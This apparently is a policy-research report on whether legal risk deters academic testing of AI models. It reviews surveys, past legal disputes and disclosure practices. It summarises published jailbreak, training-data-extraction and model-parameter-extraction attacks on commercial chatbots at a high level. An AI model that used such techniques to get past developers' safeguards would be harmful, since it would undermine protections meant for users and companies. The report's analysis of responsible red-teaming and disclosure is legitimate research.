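Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have debated the fear of legal action for much longer. In 2015 the NTIA, the agency that advised on the Section 1201 exemption, brought together researchers, companies and others to study how they handle these flaws. Its *2016 Vulnerability Management & Disclosure* summarises the resulting surveys of 414 security researchers and 285 technology providers. Sixty per cent of the researchers were concerned about legal action if they disclosed a flaw, yet 92% took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, which generally means telling the company before the public.

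If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 52% of the researchers were in both categories (60 + 92 − 100 = 52), so most of the worried researchers were disclosing flaws anyway. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* quotes the working group's similar finding that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", although it may lead researchers to disclose flaws differently. The question was about disclosure, so the survey cannot show how many people avoided looking for flaws.

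In 2017, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues noted in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that the well-known legal actions against researchers were "inherently anecdotal". This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on a few famous lawsuits, because a lawsuit may frighten thousands of people who were never at risk, or hardly anyone may hear of it.

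Adan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, among other sources, for the finding that people who audit algorithms lack shared standards, tools and protections. A lack of protection makes deterrence more likely, but the finding doesn't show how often auditors are deterred.

### The 2026 survey of threats

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI safety researchers or outside evaluators how often legal risk stopped a study. The closest recent one covers computer security. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) ran an online questionnaire from 20 December 2025 to 18 January 2026. Both are journalists who cover the field, and one received a legal threat while the survey was open. They advertised it on their own sites and on social media, and asked readers to share it. Of the 112 respondents, 90 identified themselves as security researchers and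 22 as journalists.

Legal threats had reached 52% of the 90 researchers and 55% of the 22 journalists, which is about 59 people, or 53% of everyone who answered. The report also gives an overall figure of 69%, which appears to be a share of only the 86 people who had experienced some kind of threat.

Of the people who had faced legal threats, 79% had received an informal one, such as an email or phone call, and 69% had received a formal demand, such as a letter from a law firm. Only 8%, about five people, reported a lawsuit. Seventy-three per cent had consulted a lawyer.

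Of the survey respondents who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work, and about 22 people did. Some of those who did said their employer made the decision because it did not want to fight or risk a lawsuit. One security researcher delayed publication because the company "didn't want to deal with legal intimidation". Others backed down because they had neither a lawyer nor an employer to support them. The comments about employers are relevant to universities because they suggest that an institution's caution can override a researcher's willingness to continue.

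Doe and Whittaker also asked people to rate their greatest concern about a legal threat from 1 to 10. People who chose 5 or below tended to leave their work unchanged, while those with higher scores were divided. This result is weaker than it looks because the questionnaire defined 10 as being so concerned "that I stopped work", which made some link between concern and behaviour almost inevitable.

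Legal threats may have been more effective than threats from criminals. Of the researchers whom criminals threatened, 85% did not retract or change their findings, even though some received death threats. The comparison is rough because the 63% figure for legal threats includes journalists. The difference may be because a company can carry out a legal threat openly and at little risk to itself, while many respondents did not find the criminals' threats credible.

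Of all survey respondents, 44% (49 people) said fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. This figure comes closest to measuring chilling effects, but the question covered threats from criminals as well as lawyers, and "affected" could mean anything from abandoning an investigation to publishing without a name. One researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." Others had decided not to pursue a line of research, though the survey did not count them separately.

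The survey results also don't separate academics from other researchers. Respondents could describe themselves as employed, self-employed or volunteers. A professor and a corporate security engineer would both have chosen "employed", and a graduate student could have chosen any of the three. The survey therefore cannot show whether universities back down more or less easily than companies.

### Interviews that follow a decision

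Park and Thomas interviewed eight legal professionals in addition to the 36 researchers already mentioned, according to ThreatCluster's summary, *Legal Risks Impede Cybersecurity Research Efforts* (2026). The summary lists abandoned projects among the effects researchers described. This shows that some people give up studies for legal reasons, but interviews with 36 volunteers can't show how common that is.

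Park sought participants, apparently for the same project, through a public call titled *Research on legal risk experiences*. It invited people with good or bad experiences of legal risk under US or UK law, including anyone who had needed to think seriously about the risk, "even if nothing more came of it". A researcher who considered a study and then dropped it could therefore have taken part. But the call appeared on a forum run by disclose.io, where readers already had an interest in protecting researchers.

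The interviews also help to explain why better law may not quickly reassure researchers. In Lawfare, the research team reports that participants doubted recent improvements would last, since many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. Some legal threats had also become more political, especially in social media research. One participant said political pressure on a university had ended whole research programmes and left researchers without jobs. A professor in the coalition's 2025 survey similarly said that universities "are afraid of losing funding". A university that stops a project under such pressure may cite legal reasons when it is mainly protecting its income.

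### Who answers and who is missing

Self-selection can badly distort a survey of legal threats. Suppose 2,000 people test AI systems, and 200 of them, or 10%, have given up a study because they feared legal trouble. If a quarter of those 200 answer the survey, but only 5% of the other 1,800 do, the sample will contain 50 people who gave up a study and 90 who did not. The rate in the survey would be 36%, more than three times the true 10%.

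The 2026 survey underrepresents people who left the field, which biases the result in the other direction. Sixty-two per cent of its respondents had worked in security for seven years or more. They had stayed despite any threats they received, while someone who switched to a safer subject after one frightening letter would be unlikely to see the questionnaire. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so it would be unsafe to adjust the published percentages up or down.

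The X survey also cannot establish a cancellation rate for all research on X. Respondents reported 151 projects, of which 30, or about 20%, were cancelled. But Samuel notes that researchers published more than 17,500 papers using the free API between 2020 and 2023, so the survey probably reached a small part of the field. The survey is an even poorer guide to the cancellation rate for jailbreak studies.

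Most of the organisers were also advocates. The coalition campaigns for researchers' access to data, and Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to promise not to sue. Advocates attract sympathetic respondents and choose which questions to ask. Their results can still be true, and some of them don't help the advocates' case. Doe and Whittaker, who support safe harbour laws, reported that most people who were threatened carried on, and called this one of their most encouraging findings.

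Concern about legal action is common among the researchers surveyed, and a minority change or abandon work because of it. Many more seem to adapt by hiding their names, choosing a safer target or changing how they disclose a flaw. None of the surveys gives a percentage that can be generalized to academic AI safety research as a whole.

### Putting the question to university lawyers and ethics boards

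All of these surveys questioned researchers or technology companies, and none asked general counsel or ethics boards what they had refused. The nearest equivalent is Park and Thomas's interviews with eight legal professionals, but eight is too few to show how university offices usually decide, even if all of them worked for universities. One respondent to the 2026 survey suggested asking lawyers what they had advised people who received threats.

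A survey of university lawyers should first ask how many AI-testing projects reached their office in the past year and how many the office approved, changed, refused or never answered. It should also ask how long each decision took, which law or contract clause caused the difficulty, and whether the researcher was free to ignore the advice. Confidentiality may prevent lawyers from discussing individual cases, but many could still report totals.

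Invented proposals would avoid the confidentiality problem and make universities easier to compare. Every office could receive the same plan, such as a doctoral student sending 5,000 jailbreak prompts to a commercial chatbot. Half the offices, chosen at random, would read that the terms forbid the test, and the other half that the company permits it. If the two versions were otherwise identical, a difference in approval rates would show how much the contract mattered. A second experiment could vary whether the student or the university held the account.

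Ethics boards should be asked how many AI-testing proposals they judged to be outside their remit, whether they consider a company's terms of service, and whether they send legal questions to another office. Without the last two answers, a researcher might blame the board for a decision that lawyers made.

A matching survey of academics would have to reach people who never began a risky study. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers, so a broad sample is possible. There is also a precedent for asking about avoidance. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices* explains that the research organisation asked US instructors in 2024 whether they avoided any topics with colleagues or students.

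A survey that opens with lawsuits encourages researchers to recall legal worries, and a title about legal risk may discourage those without such worries from responding. A better survey would first ask researchers for the last three study ideas they dropped and the main reason for each. It would mention cost, access, skills, ethics review and law only after that, and then ask whether they had consulted anyone at the university before giving up.

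## Studies that were threatened, delayed or stopped

Public disputes leave dated letters and court papers, which can show what happened to a particular study in more detail than a survey can. Few of these disputes concern generative AI, and most of the well-documented cases come from older research on computer security and social media.

### Precedents from computer security

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music and electronics industry group, challenged the public to remove four watermarks it planned to hide in songs to control copying. Edward Felten of Princeton and colleagues there, at Rice University and at Xerox tested whether the watermarks could survive a serious attack, and reported breaking all four. In April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present its paper, an SDMI official warned Felten in a letter that publication could lead to legal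 action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which contains Section 1201. Copies went to Princeton's general counsel and the head of Felten's department.

The authors withdrew the paper, saying they did not want to expose themselves, their employers or the conference organisers to a lawsuit. The industry side then said it had never intended to sue. With help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the authors asked a court to declare their work lawful, but Princeton did not join them as a plaintiff. They presented the paper that August, about four months late, and a judge later dismissed their case because there was no longer a live dispute.

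In 2005 Felten's doctoral student Alex Halderman found that the copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs created security holes in listeners' computers. Sony had not threatened him, but Section 1201 might have forbidden the analysis, so he and Felten spent weeks consulting lawyers before publishing. Halderman had reason to be careful, because another copy-protection company had announced in 2003 that it would sue him over an earlier paper, though it quickly dropped the plan. While the Princeton researchers waited, an independent researcher, Mark Russinovich, exposed the Sony software. The delay did little harm to the science, but during those weeks people kept playing the CDs without a warning that the researchers could have given them.

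Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in the secret algorithm used by a chip that stops a car from starting without its key. They told the chip's maker about nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen, whose cars used the chip, asked them to leave out important details, and they declined. In June 2013 the High Court in London granted a temporary injunction against publication. The judge recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to the risk of car theft.

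Birmingham said it was disappointed that the court had not accepted its defence of academic freedom and public interest, and it deferred publication of the paper while it took more advice. Radboud publicly defended the paper. The researchers published it in 2015, with one sentence removed after negotiations. A different court might have ruled the other way. In 2008 a Dutch judge refused to stop Radboud researchers, including Garcia, from publishing a paper on flaws in a smart-card chip.

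### Audits of Facebook, Instagram and X

When researchers audit a social network, the company that runs it sets the terms of use and controls the data. At New York University (NYU), Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy wanted to know who was aiming political adverts at whom on Facebook, and which political adverts the company failed to label. Their project, Ad Observatory, relied partly on volunteers who installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw. In October 2020, weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they shut down the extension and delete the data.

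The researchers carried on, with legal help from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which cut off their access to its advert archive and to CrowdTangle. The company said it was protecting users' privacy, as an order from the Federal Trade Commission required. A senior official at the commission replied that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook never sued, and volunteers could still use the extension, but the team lost the official data it needed for much of its other work.

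AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, had a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook also owned. About 1,500 volunteers installed its browser extension so that it could study which posts the app's algorithm promoted. An early analysis suggested that pictures of people showing more skin were more likely to appear in users' feeds. At a meeting in May 2021, Facebook told the group that the project broke the company's terms and European data protection law. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company also said it would move to "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. The group, which had no university to pay for its defence, took this as a threat to sue. It ended the study in July and deleted its data because it did not want to risk being sued by such a large company. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

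X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) did reach court. The nonprofit had studied whether X removed hateful posts and how much misinformation it allowed. As Nayar explains for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, X's 2023 complaint included claims that CCDH had breached a contract and violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. X blamed the group's reports for driving away advertisers and sought tens of millions of dollars.

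Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024). He used a California law that lets defendants quickly end suits aimed at their speech on public issues, and wrote that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech". MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* reports that X argued on appeal that its claims concerned data security. The Ninth Circuit's judges seemed unconvinced at a hearing around the end of September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling appears to have followed by early December, so the dismissal still stands, more than three years after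 the dispute began.

Because of how X calculated its loss, the appeal matters to academics who break a company's terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute and its allies argued that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to recover damages that stem only from harm to its reputation. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, an AI developer in California would find it harder to make a researcher pay for the business it lost when customers read about a jailbreak and left.

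Winning against a company in court does not protect a foreign researcher from government pressure. The US government has declared CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, deportable over his advocacy. On 8 September 2026 a judge dismissed his suit to prevent his detention and deportation, according to CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026). She said that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals ruling kept her from hearing them. His lawyers asked her to extend the order protecting him in the meantime.

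X has also sued Media Matters, a media-monitoring nonprofit, in several countries. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit overturned an order that had blocked the suits in Ireland and Singapore, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on the litigation. Suits in several countries are a problem for a small organisation even if it expects to win them all.

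### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which also audited the image dataset LAION-5B, studied how false rumours about elections and vaccines spread online. Its critics objected more to what it did with the results than to how it collected data, accusing it of working with the government to get platforms to remove lawful speech. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford's records, and activists sued the university and some of its researchers in a federal court in Louisiana.

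Stanford defended its researchers. The newsletter Platformer reported in June 2024 that the lawsuits and inquiries had cost the university millions of dollars. By then the observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had left the post, and Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research manager, Renée DiResta. The election research ended, but Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory. It said the child-safety work would continue and pointed out that the founding grants would soon run out.

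The legal attacks probably contributed to the decision, but the public record doesn't show how much they mattered compared with the lack of money. The attacks may also have made new grants harder to raise. The case is an imperfect comparison for model testing, because nobody had accused the observatory of breaking into a computer or evading a model's safeguards. It is better evidence of how a university behaves when defending a research group becomes expensive and politically awkward.

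### Suspensions and accusations over generative AI

The best-documented suspensions of an AI tester involve Reid Southen, a film concept artist. He found that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted film images from simple prompts, even when the user did not ask for a copy. Southen told VentureBeat that the company had banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting his results. He said Midjourney changed its terms soon afterwards to blame users for infringing images.

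Southen had no university to appeal on his behalf. He needed a new account each time he returned, and Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, described blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses. He still published the findings with the psychologist Gary Marcus in January 2024. A doctoral student might not have returned, since returning after a ban is legally riskier than the original test.

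Longpre and colleagues also knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had suspended during public-interest research, though Midjourney suspended people most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot tell what those people were testing, whether a university intervened or whether they got their accounts back. It is also unclear whether the companies knew they were suspending researchers, since a suspension could result from an automated filter reacting to a run of dangerous prompts or from a decision to punish a critic.

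The New York Times tested whether ChatGPT would reproduce its articles and used the results as evidence in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products. The Times's lead lawyer replied that the newspaper was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying, VentureBeat reported. In 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead.

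OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking as part of its own defence and did not seek damages for it. A university lawyer might still take notice, because academics who try to extract training data from a model use much the same method as the newspaper did. The Times could ignore the accusation because it already had lawyers in court and was suing for large damages, whereas a professor who received a letter accusing them of hacking would first have to find a lawyer.

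### No known lawsuit against an academic tester

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have sued an academic for testing its models. The same is true of nonprofit and independent researchers who test models in good faith, although several have lost accounts.

The closest case is a lawsuit xAI filed in July 2026 against a user it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. It is apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over output from the company's own system, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI alleges that he wrote prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. The company is seeking damages, a permanent ban on his use of Grok and a declaration that he broke its terms of service (Quartz, 2026). xAI also reported taking down 52,222 accounts so far that year, so a lawsuit remains an extremely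 unusual response.

The case has nothing to do with research, and a court would probably have little sympathy for the defendant if the allegations are true, which could make it an unhelpful precedent for academics. Jailbreak testers also write prompts to get past safeguards, so a broad ruling on the contract claim might cover someone who did so to measure a flaw and harmed nobody. Henderson and Lemley observed in 2025 that no developer was known to have gone to court to enforce such terms, but the suit has made that observation out of date.

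People who assess AI models have also faced pressure from the government. In June 2026 Anthropic brought in a leading security researcher to help examine Amazon's concerns about Anthropic's newest models. The Trump administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Security researchers have also continued to face legal threats over ordinary software. The disclose.io archive of such threats, *Research Threats*, listed 75 confirmed incidents as of July 2026, none of which concerned testing an AI model. In the most recent, from May 2026, Microsoft mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with the police in response to someone who had published unpatched Windows flaws. After criticism, the company said it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate security research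 alone.

About eight of the 75 incidents involved researchers or students at universities and colleges. In another, the threat came from someone at MIT, who warned Bill Demirkapi, then 16, of five years in jail after he told the university that he had found an exposed log file on one of its servers.

### Universities, nonprofits and individuals

| Dispute | Target | Legal action | Effect on the work |
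|---|---|---|---|
| Music watermarks | University and company researchers | Threat, then a suit by the researchers | About four months' delay |
| Sony's CD software | University researchers | None | Weeks of delay |
| Car immobiliser | Researchers at two universities | Injunction | Two years' delay |
| Ad Observatory | University researchers | Demand letter | Accounts and official data lost |
| Instagram study | Nonprofit | None, only a warning | Study ended |
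| X and CCDH | Nonprofit | Suit dismissed, appeal pending | Years of litigation |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | University and its staff | Suits and subpoenas | Election research ended |
| Midjourney images | Individual artist | None | Three bans, findings published |
| ChatGPT and the Times | Newspaper | Accusation in an existing case | Case continued |

University affiliation did not deter companies from acting against researchers. Facebook acted against Edelson and McCoy at NYU as well as AlgorithmWatch, and Volkswagen went to court over work by researchers at two universities. But institutional support seems to have affected how researchers responded. Edelson and McCoy continued their work after a formal letter, while AlgorithmWatch stopped its own after a remark in a meeting. The comparison is only suggestive, because the NYU researchers also had free outside lawyers and worked under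 a different legal system.

None of the publicly identified targets in the generative AI disputes was a university. This could mean developers treat academics more gently, or that academics behave more cautiously than artists and newspapers. Academics may also be more likely to keep a suspension quiet, because they depend on the company for other work. The anonymous cases that Longpre and colleagues knew about might include some academics.

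Birmingham defended its researchers and accepted delay when it lost, and Stanford paid to defend its researchers for about a year before the election work ended. University lawyers therefore do not appear to have been simply obstacles in these cases. However, public disputes would not include a project that a university lawyer stopped before the company heard of it.

### What the absence of lawsuits proves

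Many academics have published attacks on commercial models, often naming the product, and no developer is known to have sued them. If they had run 1,000 such studies, each with a 0.3% chance of a lawsuit, the chance of no lawsuits would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A lawyer could therefore be fairly confident that the average risk was below 0.3% per study. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the method works for any reasonable number of studies, and a larger number would lower the limit.

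A general counsel who refuses ordinary jailbreak studies for fear of a lawsuit is probably being too cautious. A developer that sued would struggle to prove damages and would look as though it were hiding a flaw. Public criticism has also made companies back down before. According to *Research Threats*, the phone-software company Carrier IQ withdrew a threat after bad publicity, and the games company Epic apologised for one on the day the story came out.

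But the calculation covers only studies that people carried out. Suppose universities had also discouraged 50 more provocative projects, each with a 10% chance of a lawsuit. Those projects would have led to about five suits if they had gone ahead. Because they didn't, the record would still show 1,000 studies and no suits. The lack of lawsuits would then be a result of the caution, so it wouldn't show that the caution was unnecessary.

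Some evidence suggests that researchers may avoid companies they expect to threaten or suspend them. The founder of the list on which *Research Threats* is based said the goal was to show which companies used threats "so researchers could avoid them", according to The Daily Swig's *Public timeline of incidents aims to further conversation surrounding security research*. Researchers who followed that advice would test other companies' products, which would reduce the number of later threats. Fear of suspension may also help explain why the AI testers known to Longpre and colleagues mostly chose models from Meta or OpenAI, though convenience is another explanation.

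This explanation is hard to extend to jailbreak testing as a whole. Academics have openly done what the terms forbid, including getting past the safety filters of leading commercial chatbots. Developers have had plenty of opportunities to sue over such work, since the papers contain most of the evidence they would need. The explanation is more plausible for tests for copied material. Midjourney reacted to Southen within hours, and OpenAI's accusation of hacking also concerned such tests. In both cases the results could support copyright claims that would cost the company far more than an embarrassing jailbreak. University lawyers have better grounds for caution about that research, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

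When no legal threats are known, we can be much less sure that none occurred than we can with lawsuits. Lawsuits normally appear in public court records, although claims taken to private arbitration might not, while an emailed warning becomes public only if somebody publishes it. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, about 59 of 112 people reported receiving legal threats, but the disclose.io archive has gathered only 75 confirmed incidents since 2000. The survey over-represents people who have been threatened, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most threats never become public. AI testers may well have received threats that nobody outside their laboratory knows about.

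A university also has to consider how much a rare dispute would cost. If the chance of a dispute is at the 0.3% limit, a $300,000 dispute adds an expected $900 to the cost of each study, which is small compared with the value of most research. A $5 million dispute adds $15,000, and some small projects would no longer seem worth the risk. Media Matters and Stanford both had legal bills in the millions, but they faced determined political opponents, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of a dispute over a student's jailbreak paper. An administrator who has those cases in mind will probably overestimate the risk.

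A company that has tolerated research can change its approach, too. Within a year of Elon Musk's takeover, Twitter had ended free data access and sued CCDH. Musk's AI company was also the first to sue a user over a model's output. A laboratory planning a three-year study of Grok has to guess how the company will behave in the third year.

The count of zero lawsuits also leaves out account suspensions, which a university's lawyers have little power to reverse. A laboratory can limit the damage by running risky tests on a separate account, with the company's agreement, and by saving results as it goes.

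## Jailbreak and model extraction studies from universities and companies compared

Researchers at universities and AI companies have run similar attacks on the same commercial models. Their papers often record whether they asked the developer first, what they withheld and what the developer changed afterwards. Comparing the papers shows whether academics can do this work at all, and whether they do it more cautiously than company researchers.

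### Two extraction studies from March 2024

In March 2024, two teams independently reported using ordinary API access to find the width of OpenAI models' internal layers, which helps outsiders estimate a model's size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) had 14 authors, of whom nine worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and four at universities. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) came from three researchers at the University of Southern California (USC).

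Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models for which they could get advance permission, so permission determined the sample even for a team led from one of the largest AI companies. OpenAI confirmed that the team's figures were correct. The team published the sizes of three models that OpenAI had since retired but, at OpenAI's request, withheld those of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It extracted a whole layer of parameters from only two of the older models, for under $20, and deleted the data afterwards.

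According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had a working attack in November 2023 and in December warned every service they believed was vulnerable. They then waited the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix. Google changed its API to make the attack harder, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024.

Finlayson and colleagues collected their data from GPT-3.5 Turbo between 1 and 19 February, while the other team was still waiting. The main text of their paper does not appear to mention permission, advance warning or confirmation from OpenAI. They estimated the model's width at about 4,096 and published the figure. OpenAI had asked the other team to withhold this kind of figure, although the two teams had tested different versions of the model.

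The USC team was less certain of its result. Its measurements pointed to a figure between 4,600 and 4,650, but the team settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would only push the measurement up. The DeepMind-led team could ask OpenAI whether its number was right. In exchange, it waited about three months and left its most interesting numbers out of the paper.

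The two teams also disagreed about whether their finding was a security flaw. Carlini and colleagues treated it as one and proposed defences. Finlayson and colleagues called it a feature, because customers could use it to detect when a provider had changed a model without telling them. They argued that knowing a model's width would not let a competitor rebuild the model. A researcher who holds that view has less reason to warn the company first, since the company might respond by removing the tool.

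OpenAI is not publicly known to have acted against the USC researchers, and their university was open about the work. ISI, a USC research institute, listed the paper among its seminars. Matthew Finlayson, a doctoral student at the time, was still studying closed models at USC two years later. In the slides for a class he taught in April 2026, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026), he suggested that students debate a law to stop companies from suing researchers who query an API to test a model. He evidently thought the legal risk was worth discussing, but it had not made him leave the field.

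### Why the company team was more careful

The company-led team asked permission, but the USC team apparently did not. If university caution were the main restraint on this research, the USC team should have been the more careful one.

One likely reason is that Google competes with OpenAI. Developers' terms commonly forbid extracting their models or using their services to build competing products. A doctoral student who measures a developer's model can plausibly say it is for research, but a company that sells its own models would find that harder to prove. Google also has far more money to lose in a lawsuit, so its researchers may have needed permission more than the USC team did.

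Professional habit is another possible explanation, since several members of the DeepMind-led team had worked on security for years, and security researchers usually warn a company before publishing. A single pair of studies is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that researchers at a university can sometimes be freer than those at a large company.

### Two studies from 2023

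In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 examples of ChatGPT's training data for about $200 in queries. They found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. Their disclosure statement describes notifying OpenAI but does not mention permission to run the tests.

ChatGPT then began to flag the type of request used in the study as a possible violation of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. However, Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* noted that OpenAI's written terms did not explicitly prohibit such a request. A student repeating the study would have received a warning that the original team had not, even if the terms had not changed, and a cautious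 supervisor might reasonably have taken it as a ban.

The best-known academic jailbreak study, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found that jailbreaks developed on open-weight models often worked on commercial chatbots too. The success rate reached 84% on OpenAI's models but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, then released its code and examples of the chatbots' responses.

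| Study | Authors' employers | Contact with the developer | What the team withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, three universities | Permission before testing, then 90 days' notice | Sizes of two models |
| Finlayson and colleagues | USC | None mentioned | Nothing apparent |
| Nasr and colleagues | Google DeepMind, five universities | 90 days' notice | All findings until the notice period ended |
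| Zou and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, Google DeepMind, a nonprofit, Bosch | Notice before publication | Code released |

### What the four studies rule out

These papers show that legal caution does not make it impossible for academics to attack commercial models. University researchers took part in all four studies, and on the USC paper they worked without a company. The tests were also cheap. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost of theirs at under $1,000, which a small grant could cover. Legal caution could still be stopping many such studies, since teams that gave up would have left no paper.

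Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, both then at Google DeepMind, co-authored three of the four studies, all but the USC one. The ChatGPT training data study had ten authors, seven of whom listed DeepMind as an affiliation, three of them alongside a university. These papers are therefore better evidence of what academics can do with well-known company researchers than of what they can do alone.

A co-author at a large company can help because the company has lawyers who know the field and its researchers are more likely to know someone at the developer. OpenAI gave permission to the DeepMind-led team, while the MIT laboratory that Shayne Longpre described to the Copyright Office never got a reply to its email. One member of the DeepMind-led team, Eric Wallace, already worked at OpenAI. He had been at UC Berkeley when he co-wrote the training data study a few months earlier. It is unclear from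 the papers whether he helped arrange the permission, but few university teams have a colleague inside the company they want to test.

The universities may be unusual too. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Cornell and ETH Zurich have large computer science departments whose staff have published security research for decades, so a professor there can point to colleagues who have done similar work safely. The contracts office at a small college may never have seen such a project.

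The USC study is the hardest to explain away because its first author was a student, it had no company co-author, and the team collected its data before the DeepMind-led paper was public. But the student had two faculty co-authors and a national fellowship, and USC is a well-funded research university. The study also posed little danger to the public, since knowing a model's width does not help anyone make a weapon. A student on a visa who wanted to extract private records from a chatbot would face greater risks.

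### Disclosure in 2026

Researchers still have not agreed on their obligations to the developers whose models they attack. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models and defences against them, found that some papers release their code openly, some delay its release, and some include a statement about responsible disclosure. The survey did not endorse any of these practices but called for a more uniform norm. It advised researchers to consider contacting developers before publication, especially if an attack works on commercial systems already in use.

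A jailbreak paper from June 2026, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, shows how researchers make these decisions for themselves. The team planned to release its code and trained models without restriction but to withhold the attack prompts and the answers they produced. It reasoned that anybody could use a finished prompt, while using the code requires some skill and computing power. The team did not seek ethics board approval because it had recruited no outside participants and one of the authors had judged the models' answers.

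OpenAI asked the DeepMind-led team to keep model sizes secret, which protected the company's confidential information. The 2026 team chose to keep prompts secret for the public's safety. Anyone counting withheld results as a sign of legal caution would have to separate these two cases. University lawyers may also be more cautious because they have no agreed standard for judging a student's plan.

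### Why researchers test Llama and ChatGPT

Legal caution may affect which model researchers attack more than whether they attack one. Most of the red teaming that Longpre and colleagues knew of in early 2024 used models such as Llama 2 or ChatGPT. Researchers could test a downloaded copy of Llama without risking an account, and OpenAI's models performed well, had an API and were widely used. Legal caution alone doesn't easily explain ChatGPT's popularity with testers, since OpenAI's terms also restricted such tests. But OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so caution may have steered testers away from stricter companies such as Midjourney without limiting them to open-weight models.

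Using Llama does not remove the legal risk. Meta's terms have forbidden users to circumvent safety measures, and the Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. A team that jailbreaks Llama may be breaking a contract, as a team that jailbreaks ChatGPT does. The practical difference is that Meta cannot switch off a copy on a university's computer, so a preference for Llama is better evidence of a fear of losing access than of a fear of being sued.

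A study that moves to an open-weight model can still test the commercial product. Zou and colleagues developed their attacks mostly on open-weight models, then tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's chatbot. This approach reduces the number of forbidden queries a team has to send. It works less well when the attacks do not transfer, as with Claude, where the success rate was low.

### Other reasons to use an open-weight model

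Many experiments require access to a model's internals. Zou and colleagues developed their jailbreaks using internal calculations that commercial chatbots do not reveal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined whether the numbers that an API returns can leak information that users would expect to stay hidden. To find out how much leaked, the researchers had to compare those numbers with the model's internal values, so even if every developer had promised not to sue, they would have needed a model whose internals they could inspect.

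The largest relevant count comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. The study reviewed highly cited papers published between 2019 and 2024 and found 258 that used open-weight models in ways that required the weights and 137 that used closed models, which researchers can reach only through the developer's website or API. About two-thirds of the open-model papers retrained the model for a particular task, and 27% examined its internal workings. Researchers who used closed models almost always only sent prompts.

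The team reviewed more than 550 papers that mentioned open-weight models and only about 200 that mentioned closed ones, so these totals do not show that open-weight models are nearly twice as popular. Most of the papers were also not about safety. A more serious problem for studying legal caution is that the team deliberately left out papers that only sent prompts to an open-weight model. A legal motive would be easiest to find in those papers, because the researchers could have used a commercial chatbot instead.

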